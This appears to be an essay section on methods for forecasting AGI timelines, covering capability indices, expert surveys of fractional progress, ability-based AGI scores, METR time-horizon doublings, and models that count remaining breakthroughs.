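Even a perfect forecast of effective compute would not show that capability rises with it. Testing whether it does requires a measure of capability that doesn't use compute as an input, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines scores from many benchmarks so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that a model with capability *C* should get an average score of

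1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark with difficulty *D*. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores change around that point. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but a model that goes from 140 to 150 on the index should improve from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

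On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for every model and benchmark. It did so to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to compare models directly, according to its *Our latest work*. The scores that follow are from early September, before the switch, so small differences between them may not hold under the new method.

GPT-5 is hard to explain by counting only training compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier. Yet Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150.0 and GPT-4.5 at 137.6. That 12.4-point gain is larger than the 11.4-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which took OpenAI nearly two years. Grok 4, which had the largest published compute estimate at the time, scored 146.9, about the same as OpenAI's o3 from three months earlier.

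A forecaster who counts effective compute can reply, probably correctly, that OpenAI used its compute better, mainly by training GPT-5 to reason. But if the forecaster infers GPT-5's effective compute only from its high score, the count couldn't have predicted that score or been proved wrong by it. To test the count, the forecaster would have to measure the gain from reasoning separately and in advance, and Aschenbrenner found that gain the hardest to put on his scale.

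The trend in the index suggests that unhobbling matters a lot. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not use reasoning. If the effective compute of base models grew by one order of magnitude a year, as Aschenbrenner expected, that growth accounts for fewer than half of the 14 points. This fits his view that unhobbling would be very important, but it is a problem for reading his chart as a forecast of capability.

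It is also doubtful that each order of magnitude of compute brings the same gain. Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on the same amount of text, so the version with 70 billion parameters took about ten times as much compute as the version with 7 billion, and it scored 15 points higher. With Llama 3.1, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters added 10 points, and going from 70 billion to 405 billion added only 3.5. These gains work out to about 15, 11 and 5 points per order of magnitude of compute. The decline may be partly an illusion, since the uncertainty ranges overlap and Meta used the largest Llama 3.1 model to help train the smaller ones. But a decline would be expected if extra compute brings smaller gains at larger scales.

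Epoch AI says that in theory a 10-point gain on the index should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that the numbers are arbitrary and have no maximum. No score therefore marks the point at which a model counts as AGI. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that even the size of each interval depends on modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ. It adds that people design benchmarks around the models of their time, so the apparent acceleration in 2024 may be an artefact of measurement. If current benchmarks favour the kinds of problems reasoning models are good at, the difference between 14 and 6 points a year overstates how much more capable those models are in general.

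A single score can also hide uneven progress. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) divides the index into four abilities. Models had already passed every group of people in the comparison on scientific knowledge and reasoning. But the best models were only just matching a skilled generalist on multi-step tasks in the summer of 2026, and human experts were still ahead on "fluid intelligence".

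Tests on real work show the same gap between index scores and the kind of AGI that Aschenbrenner forecast. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work. None of the six, including the two with the highest index scores, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

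## Estimating the share of the distance already covered

Some forecasters estimate what share of the distance to human-level ability the field has covered, rather than counting inputs to AI. They then use the time that took to calculate how long the rest would take at the same pace.

After a conference in 2012, Robin Hanson, who did AI research from 1985 to 1993, estimated this share in *AI Progress Estimate*. He guessed that in twenty years, work on probability in AI, the area he knew best, had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability, without noticeably speeding up. A few other people at the conference who had been in the field that long roughly agreed. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, of which 180 to 380 remain. Hanson himself concluded more loosely that the rest would probably take at least a century, and maybe a great many centuries.

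Hanson kept asking experts the same question until 2017. He wanted them to judge their field as people conceived of it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can find some area where progress was great. The research group AI Impacts lists the answers in its *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). The table gives some of these answers and the time each field would need to cover the remaining distance at its average pace.

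| Field | Expert and year | Covered in 20 years | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Less than 1% | More than 1,980 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Less than 0.5% | More than 3,980 |
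| Constraint satisfaction (e.g. timetabling) | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | 0 |

In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), AI Impacts used the responses of Hanson's experts to calculate a median of 372 years from 2020 until human-level AI. The calculation assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. AI Impacts acknowledges that reaching human level in a few subfields might be enough, or that an essential subfield might not exist yet.

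A constant pace would also require an enormous amount of compute. In the twenty years before 2012, the compute AI researchers used grew roughly a thousandfold. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance in that time, and each further 5% needs another thousandfold increase. The remaining 95% would need nineteen such increases, or 57 orders of magnitude. Even a project that started from a single operation would end up at 10⁵⁷ FLOP, 10¹⁶ times Cotra's estimate for all of evolution. Someone who accepts the 5% therefore has to think either that compute contributed little to the progress or that later increases will cover more of the distance than earlier ones did.

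### Newcomers and veterans

AI Impacts asked a more careful version of the question in a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Respondents named the subfield they had worked in longest and said how many years they had spent there. They then considered how far the subfield had been from roughly human-level ability at its tasks when they started, and estimated how much of that distance it had since covered. AI Impacts used 107 of the answers, excluding those about subfields that had already reached human level, and extrapolated them in the same way as Hanson's.

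| Respondents | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Less than 10 years in the subfield | 24 |
| Everyone in the 2016 survey | 36 |
| At least 10 years | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 142 |
| Hanson's experts | 372 |

Experience makes a large difference, and one likely reason is acceleration, which 67% of the 2016 respondents reported. Suppose a field's ability doubles every ten years and is now half of human level, so it will reach human level in ten years. A researcher who joined five years ago saw it rise from 35% to 50% of human level, which is 23% of the distance that remained when they joined. At that average pace, the rest would take 17 years. A researcher who joined twenty years ago saw it rise from 12.5% to 50%, or 43% of the distance, and would forecast another 27 years. Both forecasts are too long, but the second is worse because its average includes more of the slow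 early years.

The veteran's forecast in this example is only about 1.6 times as long as the newcomer's. In the survey, answers from people with at least 20 years of experience implied forecasts about six times as long as those from people with less than ten, so acceleration may not explain the whole difference. AI Impacts suggests that less experienced researchers may also overrate the progress they have seen. The most experienced group also had only eight people.

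The same survey asked some researchers when there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 40 years, or 2056, the same year that the extrapolated shares gave for the whole sample. This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because if most researchers saw acceleration and expected it to continue, their dates should have been earlier than a constant pace implies. They may have expected acceleration but also thought that doing every task would take longer than reaching human level in one subfield, so that the two effects happened to cancel out.

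The methods disagree by more than three centuries if we compare against Hanson's experts, whose estimates of the share covered imply a date of 2392. His group was much more experienced and included people from subfields outside machine learning. Extrapolating from their answers also assumes a constant pace, but four of the nine who commented on the pace said it was increasing.

Directly stated dates are also an imperfect check on the shares. In 2016, AI Impacts found an average forecast of about 30 years among researchers who had studied in Asia and 74 years among those who had studied in North America. The forecasts also depend on wording. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts reported an overall forecast of 36.6 years, but warned that in 2016 a similar question about automating all jobs had produced much later dates.

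### Scoring ten abilities

A forecaster can divide general intelligence into parts and test each one, instead of asking experts for a single impression. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this for the abilities of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities by how scores on different tests vary together. Each of the ten abilities is worth 10% of an "AGI score", and 100% counts as AGI.

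| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples instead of fixing one set of questions. They let people grade a system using the best tests available, so two graders could reach different total scores. To test memory storage, a grader might ask a system to recall an address it heard earlier in the day. For retrieval, four of the ten points depend on not making things up, and neither model earned any of them.

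Cardie said that natural language processing had covered a fifth of the distance, which implied another eighty years at a constant pace. Only twelve years later, GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing. The tests don't cover everything her field was trying to do, but the result still suggests that a constant pace was a poor assumption for language.

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take about 42 months, until early 2029. But the gains were uneven. Ten of the 30 points came from images and sound, for which GPT-4 had scored zero. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, which account for 23 of the 43 missing points, did not improve, so extrapolating each ability separately would give no date for AGI.

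The blog post *Continual Learning* makes this argument about memory storage, which it treats as part of the larger problem of getting a system to keep learning from experience. Forecasters have no trend to extrapolate until an ability starts to improve from zero. The post concludes that if AGI needs this ability and nobody knows how to build it, any confident timeline for AGI is an illusion.

A score of zero is a good reason to doubt a precise forecast of when AI will gain an ability, but it is weak evidence that the ability is far away. GPT-4 scored zero for on-the-spot reasoning, and GPT-5 scored seven out of ten less than two and a half years later. A forecaster who had only GPT-4's score would have had no trend to extrapolate.

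Adam Khoja, one of the score's creators, used the missing points to forecast dates. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott assessed each ability and expected ordinary engineering to fix most of the problems. For example, Anthropic's models already made things up much less often than GPT-5, which suggested that better retrieval was within reach. But Khoja and Hiscott thought memory storage would need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

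Khoja's median is close to September 2028, when the simple extrapolation reaches 95%, but he bases it mostly on his judgement of how hard each problem is. Nobody can yet check his forecast against a longer series of official scores, because in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website.

### How weights change the share

Suppose a system scores 90% on language, 60% on perception and 0% on learning from experience. The share of the distance to AGI it has covered depends on how much each ability counts.

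| Weights for language, perception and learning | Share covered | Share left | Years left at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 72% | 28% | 1.9 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 30% | 70% | 11.7 |

The system and its history are the same in every row. Even with equal weights, the score depends on how finely someone divides the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues count knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics separately, so abilities that language models learn well from text make up 30% of the total. Combining these three into one ability and weighting the resulting eight equally would lower GPT-5's score from 57% to 47%.

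Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes the list of abilities, which comes from psychology that predates the dispute about AI, from the weights and test adaptations, which were chosen later.

A weighted average also lets a strength make up for a weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of a system that scores 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage. It still earns nine points toward AGI, though it can't retain anything new from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar warning about a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage. They recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

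*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a stricter way of averaging the ten scores. The geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single very low score pulls down the total. The paper averages the results of a range of methods, from the ordinary average to one that penalizes low scores even more than the geometric mean. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58%, the paper's figure for its ordinary average, to 24%.

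A single zero score would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% would give about 39%. The choice of replacement value, though meant as a technical detail, changes the result more than most real improvements in the model would.

Fourati also imagined a successor to GPT-5 that scored 30% on memory storage and was otherwise the same. Its ordinary average would be only three points higher, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. The stricter geometric mean may better describe how badly a lack of memory limits a system today. But it makes the remaining distance shrink suddenly when someone fixes the worst weakness, and it can't be used to predict when that will happen.

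The choice of weights matters less when abilities improve together. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites Krakauer's analysis of models' scores on four benchmarks. In 2023 and 2024, one common factor accounted for 92% of the variation, so most ways of weighting the benchmarks would have ranked models similarly. After reasoning models arrived, that share fell to 64%.

Some percentages have no published formula. In *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*, an analyst raises a percentage after notable advances, and it had reached 92% by March 2025. His definition of AGI requires a system to match the average person and to act in the physical world. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities, yet seven months later they gave GPT-5 only 57%. Subtracting either number from 100% gives the share left only on the scale that produced it.

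### How quickly a percentage can change

Even when everyone accepts the scale, the share of the distance left is a poor guide to the time left. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. That first 5% had taken five years, counting from GPT-3's release in 2020, and at that rate the other 95% would have taken 95 more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% about 14 months after the benchmark's release, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

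ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% among the models available when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the beginning of September. A forecaster who extended the March-to-July trend in a straight line would have expected only about 40% by early September.

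Part of the explanation is that the same improvement in ability changes a percentage score less near 0% or 100% than in the middle. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes for its capability index, an improvement that raises a model's score from 0.5% to 5% would, if repeated, raise it to about 36% and then to 85%. Steady improvement therefore barely changes the score for a long time, then raises it quickly. Models with very different abilities can all score close to zero, so a score of 0.5% can't show how far along the flat part of the curve a model is.

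The two FrontierMath scores also come from different sets of problems. The original Tier 4 had 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version with 43, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath's tiers. If Tier 4 had the same error rate and every error made a problem impossible to answer correctly, the best model of July 2025 would have scored about 9% on the sound problems instead of 5%. So the correction could explain only a few percentage points of the rise.

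Other changes of test are harder to adjust for. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In plain percentages, a one-point gap between models on MMLU corresponded to about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro. On a scale that corrects for the compression of scores near 0% and 100%, the gaps were almost the same, though with only six models Costa couldn't have reliably detected a difference much smaller than 25%. A forecaster who joins the two exams into one trend has to choose a scale first, and the choice affects how fast progress appears.

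The same model's score on the same test can also change with the software around it. On the day GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% when ARC Prize ran it with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's context. The share left was 37.3% or 0.1%, depending on the setup. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models and doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, does call Astra AGI, though only "barely competent", so no distance is left by Forrester's definition.

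### Counting doublings in task length

METR uses a scale with no maximum. It measures how long skilled people take to complete tasks, mostly in software, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026.

To turn a time horizon into a distance, a forecaster has to choose a finish line. People work about 2,000 hours a year, so one candidate is a task that takes a person a year. Sixteen hours is only 0.8% of that. But measured in doublings, models had covered more than half the distance from GPT-4's horizon to the finish line, with 8.1 doublings behind them and 7 to go:

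log₂(2,000 / 16) ≈ 7.

Reaching a horizon of three years of work, or 6,000 hours, takes 8.6 doublings. How long that takes depends on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about seven months since 2019. Several later estimates, including one by the UK AI Security Institute, are close to four months.

| Finish line | Doublings from 16 hours | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
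|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 25 months | 34 months | 60 months |

Counting from March 2026, 28 months ends in July 2028 and 34 months in January 2029. In 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who devised the "Compute Fairy" scenario, lowered the task length his forecast requires from three years to one year. At four months per doubling, that brings the date forward by about six months, even if no model has improved. The change is small because a threefold difference in the required length is only 1.6 doublings. Disagreement about the doubling time makes a larger difference in the table.

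The starting point is uncertain too. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so Mythos Preview's horizon could have been much longer. If it was 32 hours, the forecasts require one fewer doubling. More seriously, METR can't use these tasks to check whether newer models are still following the trend. A forecaster who counts seven doublings from 16 hours is extrapolating entirely beyond the range METR trusts.

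A system that fails half the time may also not be good enough. METR publishes a shorter horizon for 80% success. If it were a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, a forecaster who required 80% success would count 2.3 more doublings, or about nine more months at one doubling every four months.

The doubling time depends on which tasks METR uses. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both its old and new sets of tasks. Models whose horizons differed by a factor of 2 on the old set differed by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. If that relationship held generally, a doubling time of four months on the new tasks would correspond to 4.8 months on the old ones, and a one-year horizon would be 34 months away instead of 28. The estimate is rough because it is based on only seven models, and the true difference could be very small or nearly twice as large. Independent measurements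 would help, but METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's sample.

It's also unclear whether a year-long task is just a longer version of a day-long one. Khoja and Hiscott argue that keeping everything in working memory can mask models' lack of long-term memory, but isn't practical over weeks or months. If so, the trend could slow somewhere between 16 and 2,000 hours, a range that METR's current tasks can't reliably measure. But people usually divide a year of work into pieces and keep notes, and a system that could do the same might complete a year-long project without the kind of memory that Hendrycks and colleagues test.

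## Counting the breakthroughs that remain

Some missing abilities, such as storing new memories, may require an idea that nobody has had yet. In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, published a dated list of the major technical insights in the history of AI, along with an interactive model that uses the list to estimate how long the remaining insights will take.

The Median Group tried to separate new ideas from growth in compute by defining an insight as a fundamental advance in understanding that lets a system do more without using more resources. *More Insight Timelines* describes the list of insights as covering all those required for current AI, going back to China's Han dynasty. Chinese mathematicians of that period solved systems of linear equations by eliminating one unknown at a time, much as software does today.

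### From a list to a date

The user of the model guesses what share of the necessary insights researchers have already found. If they have found *N* insights, and these make up a share *p* of the total, then the total is *N*/*p*. Researchers who keep finding *r* insights a year will need another

*N*(1 − *p*) / (*pr*) years.

Suppose that researchers have found 200 insights and find three more each year. Both numbers are invented. The last column shows what happens if the rate starts at three and grows by 5% a year.

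| Share already found | Insights left | Years left at a steady rate | Years left at a growing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 11 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 80% | 50 | 17 | 12 |
| 50% | 200 | 67 | 29 |
| 10% | 1,800 | 600 | 69 |

At a steady rate of discovery, the estimated time to AGI ranges from less than four years to 600, depending on the guessed number of remaining insights, and the list of past insights doesn't rule out any of these guesses. The other inputs matter much less. If researchers found four insights a year instead of three, every figure in the third column would fall by only a quarter. Sustained growth in the rate has a larger effect and narrows the gap between optimists and pessimists.

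The threshold for what counts as an insight doesn't change the estimated dates as long as a stricter standard removes the same fraction of old, recent and future insights. A user who accepted only one in ten of the insights would then have 20 past insights and a rate of 0.3 a year, and would get the same dates. If the stricter standard removes mostly recent insights, the rate falls by a larger fraction than the total does, and AGI looks further away.

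Users also have to keep the total fixed as time passes. Someone who guessed 50% in 2018 was assuming a total of 400 insights. Eight years later, at three a year, researchers would have found 224 of them, or 56%. If the user still felt the field was halfway there and entered 50% again, the total would rise to 448 and the estimated time to AGI would be 75 years instead of 59.

A user unwilling to commit to one share can spread probability over several, or use a Pareto distribution, the power law that Cotton-Barratt applied to problems of unknown difficulty. To estimate the rate, the Median Group took discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, the type of network that preceded the transformer, and fitted a straight line to the record since 1945. In the version of the model that Epoch AI summarized in a 2023 review of AGI forecasts, AGI had a 4% chance of arriving by 2030, 8% by 2050 and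 15% by 2100. The median date was after the year 3000.

The median is this late mostly because the distribution has a long tail. With the invented figures above and a power law whose exponent *k* is 0.2, AGI has a 5% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 17% chance within a century, but the median is more than 2,000 years away, because this exponent gives even odds that AGI needs at least 32 times as many insights as people have found since antiquity. If *k* is 1 and the historical record is the same, the chances are 23% and 60%, and the median is 67 years away.

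Epoch AI asked its staff to divide their confidence among five forecasting models. On average, they gave the insights model a weight of 0.03, compared with 0.50 for Cotra's biological anchors and 0.28 for Davidson's semi-informative priors. According to the review, the straight line could also be wrong in either direction. Later insights will take longer if researchers have been picking the easiest ones first, but they will come sooner if growing investment makes research more productive.

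### Whether past discoveries reveal the share

Estimating how many discoveries are left, using the record of those already made, is similar to estimating how many species ecologists have not yet seen. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya, asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he could expect to find if he went back. Corbet had caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice and 44 three times, along with many more common ones.

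The species that Corbet caught once are the most informative. If there are many of them, there are probably many others that he only just missed. I. J. Good and George Toulmin turned this idea into a formula in 1956. If *n*₁ species have turned up once, *n*₂ twice and so on, then further trapping that lasts *t* times as long as the original should produce about

*n*₁*t* − *n*₂*t*² + *n*₃*t*³ − …

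new species. For another two years of trapping, *t* is 1, and Corbet's figures give about 75.

The formula breaks down when *t* is larger than 1, because it multiplies each successive term by a higher power of *t*. For four more years of trapping, *t* is 2. The first 14 terms from Corbet's records add up to about minus 188,000 new species, while the first 15 add up to plus 8,400. The swings come from the species he caught many times. The 14th term multiplies the number of species caught 14 times by 2¹⁴, so one more or one fewer such species would change the total by more than 16,000.

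Statisticians can reduce this instability by giving the later terms less weight. *Optimal prediction of the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016) shows that the longest reliable projection, as a multiple of the original sample, still grows only with the logarithm of the number of specimens. Collecting ten times as many butterflies therefore extends the range by a fixed amount, and no method can do much better without further assumptions about how common the unseen species are. If researchers have found 10% of the insights needed for AGI, the remainder to be estimated is nine times as large as the sample.

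The number of undiscovered ideas is harder to estimate than the number of unseen butterflies, even at short range. A forecaster applying the formula to ideas would need to know how many times people have independently discovered each one. Some have been discovered repeatedly. For example, several researchers worked out versions of backpropagation, the method of calculating how each parameter contributes to a network's error, between 1970 and 1986. But scientists publish what they find, and other people then use the idea instead of discovering it again, so most insights will appear in the record once.

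If all 200 insights in the example appeared exactly once, the formula would predict 200*t* new ones. This prediction grows linearly without limit, as the steady-rate model already assumes, and contains no information about *p*.

Near-simultaneous discoveries might be more useful. If separate groups often reached the same idea within a few months of each other, they would probably be drawing on a fairly small stock of ideas within reach. But finding one idea can bring others within reach. For example, researchers needed capable language models before they could work out how to train them to reason. Even a good estimate of today's stock could therefore miss most of what researchers will find later, and it would also include ideas that AGI doesn't need.

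The number of insights per researcher appears to have fallen, which might seem to be another sign that few insights are left. The Median Group's line is straight, implying a constant rate of insights, while the field has grown a great deal. At Davidson's estimate of 11% growth a year, the number of AI researchers doubles about every 6.6 years. If the rate of insights is constant, the average researcher's contribution halves in the same time.

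This is poor evidence that the end is near. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that continuing to double the number of components on a chip at the usual pace required more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chip designers needed more people for each improvement, but they kept finding improvements for decades. The record of AI insights likewise fits both a nearly exhausted supply and a huge one that gets steadily harder to reach.

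### Lists of what is missing

Many experts skip the statistics and say what they think is missing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that human-level AI would take several conceptual breakthroughs. He discussed four areas:

- understanding language and common sense;
- building up concepts and theories cumulatively, as scientists do;
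- discovering high-level actions, so that a system can plan a long project without considering every small movement;
- managing its own mental activity, which includes deciding what is worth thinking about.

Russell did not think a need for breakthroughs made AGI distant. He likes to cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in a speech in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Within a day or so of reading a report of the speech, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The example also shows that an idea can take years to put into practice, since the first reactor did not run until December 1942.

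*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written around the start of 2025, counts breakthroughs to estimate the earliest plausible date for AGI. It defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that don't exist yet. The roughly two years between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o3 had arguably produced one major breakthrough, training models to reason. Several more seemed necessary, so the remaining work should take at least twice as long, or four years. AGI before the end of 2028 was therefore hard to imagine without a run of luck.

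Two of the missing breakthroughs in that forecast are continuous learning and access to "knowledge in the world", such as notes and to-do lists that a system can write and revise. Others would have to make language models useful for messy problems that are inseparable from their real-world context. According to the essay, it is unclear how that could happen quickly. By the essay's estimate, reaching AGI within three or four years would require at least one breakthrough a year on the scale of reasoning training. In its slow scenario, developers make one only every few years.

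Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a lower count at Davos in January 2026. He thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, and put the chance of reaching it by the end of the decade at about 50%. He mentioned four gaps: learning from a few examples, learning continuously, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. His count can be right only if one breakthrough closes more than one gap, or if ordinary engineering closes some of them.

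Another list, from 2023 or later, contains six unsolved problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. According to the same source, language models had made no progress on any of them. Its example for data efficiency is the 971,000 human games that DeepMind used to start training AlphaStar. At ten minutes each, those games would take more than 18 years to play without a break.

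The lists have a lot in common. All of them include some form of planning and of learning that continues over time. By late 2026, the evidence on the main items looked like this:

| Item | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Language | GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing in 2025. |
| Planning | Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, mostly on software tasks. |
| Generalization | The best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months. |
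| Learning from video | Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned enough from video to plan simple robot movements. |
| Notes and to-do lists | Coding assistants such as Claude Code keep both. |
| Continual learning | GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage. |
| Reliability | No model met the standard for an employee in the November 2026 test on office work. |

The result on generalization is the hardest to reconcile with the claim of no progress. The list of six gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that could learn 57 Atari games but could not play a 58th it had never seen. ARC-AGI-3 tests almost exactly this ability to play unfamiliar games, though a sceptic can object that its environments are small and artificial.

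The list's author doubted that a system could learn from video by predicting every pixel, because a scene can continue in too many ways. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to predict an abstract summary of a video's missing parts. After training on more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings, the model could plan how to pick up and move objects in laboratories it had not seen. This is a real advance on the problem as the list stated it, but the model still learns far less from watching than a child does.

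Continual learning has more proposals than solutions. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) described a network whose parts update at different speeds, and Google presented this as a new paradigm for continual learning. The researchers tested it on models much smaller than the leading ones, so it is not yet clear whether the idea is one of the breakthroughs on these lists.

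Russell's first item shows how hard it is to know which ideas are missing. Language models became fluent by scaling up the transformer, which Google researchers had published two years before *Human Compatible* came out. An important part of the solution already existed, but few people could tell how capable it would become with more compute. Some of the breakthroughs that experts now list as missing could already have been published.

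The opposite mistake is to list an idea that turns out to be unnecessary. Issawiki's *List of breakthroughs plausibly needed for AGI* suggests going through an encyclopedia of the cognitive sciences and Judea Pearl's work on causality to estimate how many insights AGI would require. It quotes an old blog post that treats Bayes nets, diagrams of how variables influence one another, as a prime example of a deep insight about the architecture of intelligence. The leading language models of the 2020s do not have Bayes nets built into their architecture. They may have learned something equivalent during training, but if so, nobody had to design it.

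The list's author concludes from the six problems that AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years, and that nobody can say whether it is 30 or 120 years away. The second claim makes the first harder to defend. Someone who has no idea how researchers will solve these problems has little basis for ruling out that they will do so soon. Six breakthroughs in five years would be fast, but the six problems may not need six breakthroughs. A method that let a system learn a concept from two examples would probably improve both data efficiency and generalization. Reliability might instead need hundreds of small fixes.

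### One breakthrough or several

People disagree as much about past breakthroughs as about future ones. In *what were the biggest discoveries innovations in ai and ml*, an online discussion, someone asked for an independent list of important developments in AI. The replies named eight, including the perceptron (an early neural network), Deep Blue's chess victory, GPT-2, AlphaGo and AlphaZero. One person suggested combining AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which makes seven. Another credited the current boom to only two ideas, reverse-mode automatic differentiation (the calculation behind backpropagation) and computing on graphics chips. The second might not count as a breakthrough under the Median Group's definition, because graphics chips mainly provide more compute.

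A strict definition could settle some of these cases. *The Einstein Test* (2025) describes a test for superintelligence based on whether a machine can produce insights comparable to special relativity. It defines a "creative and disruptive insight" as one that introduces concepts that were not present in any appreciable form before and that lead to significant changes in human affairs. Applying the first condition requires judging how similar earlier ideas were. Nobody can check the second until years after the discovery, so the definition is of little use for counting recent breakthroughs.

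The transformer is a good test of the first condition. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced attention for machine translation in 2014. Attention lets a network weigh different parts of a text. Other researchers introduced residual connections in 2015 and layer normalization in 2016, both of which make deep networks easier to train. The transformer's main novelty in 2017 was to rely on attention alone, without the step-by-step processing of earlier language networks. People could disagree about whether it was a new idea or a good combination of old ones with a part removed.

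Reasoning training has a similar history. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is decades old. In early 2022, Google researchers showed that language models did better on difficult problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. A few months later, another group trained a model on its own explanations, keeping only those that had led to correct answers. OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to such reasoning on a much larger scale to train o1, which it released in September 2024.

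The next table applies three standards to the ten years from the attention paper to o1.

| What counts | Breakthroughs | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with no close precedent | 0 | – |
| Combinations that changed the field (the transformer and reasoning training) | 2 | 5 years |
| The separate parts (attention, residual connections, layer normalization, attention alone, written-out steps, training on a model's own reasoning, large-scale reinforcement learning) | 7 | 1.4 years |

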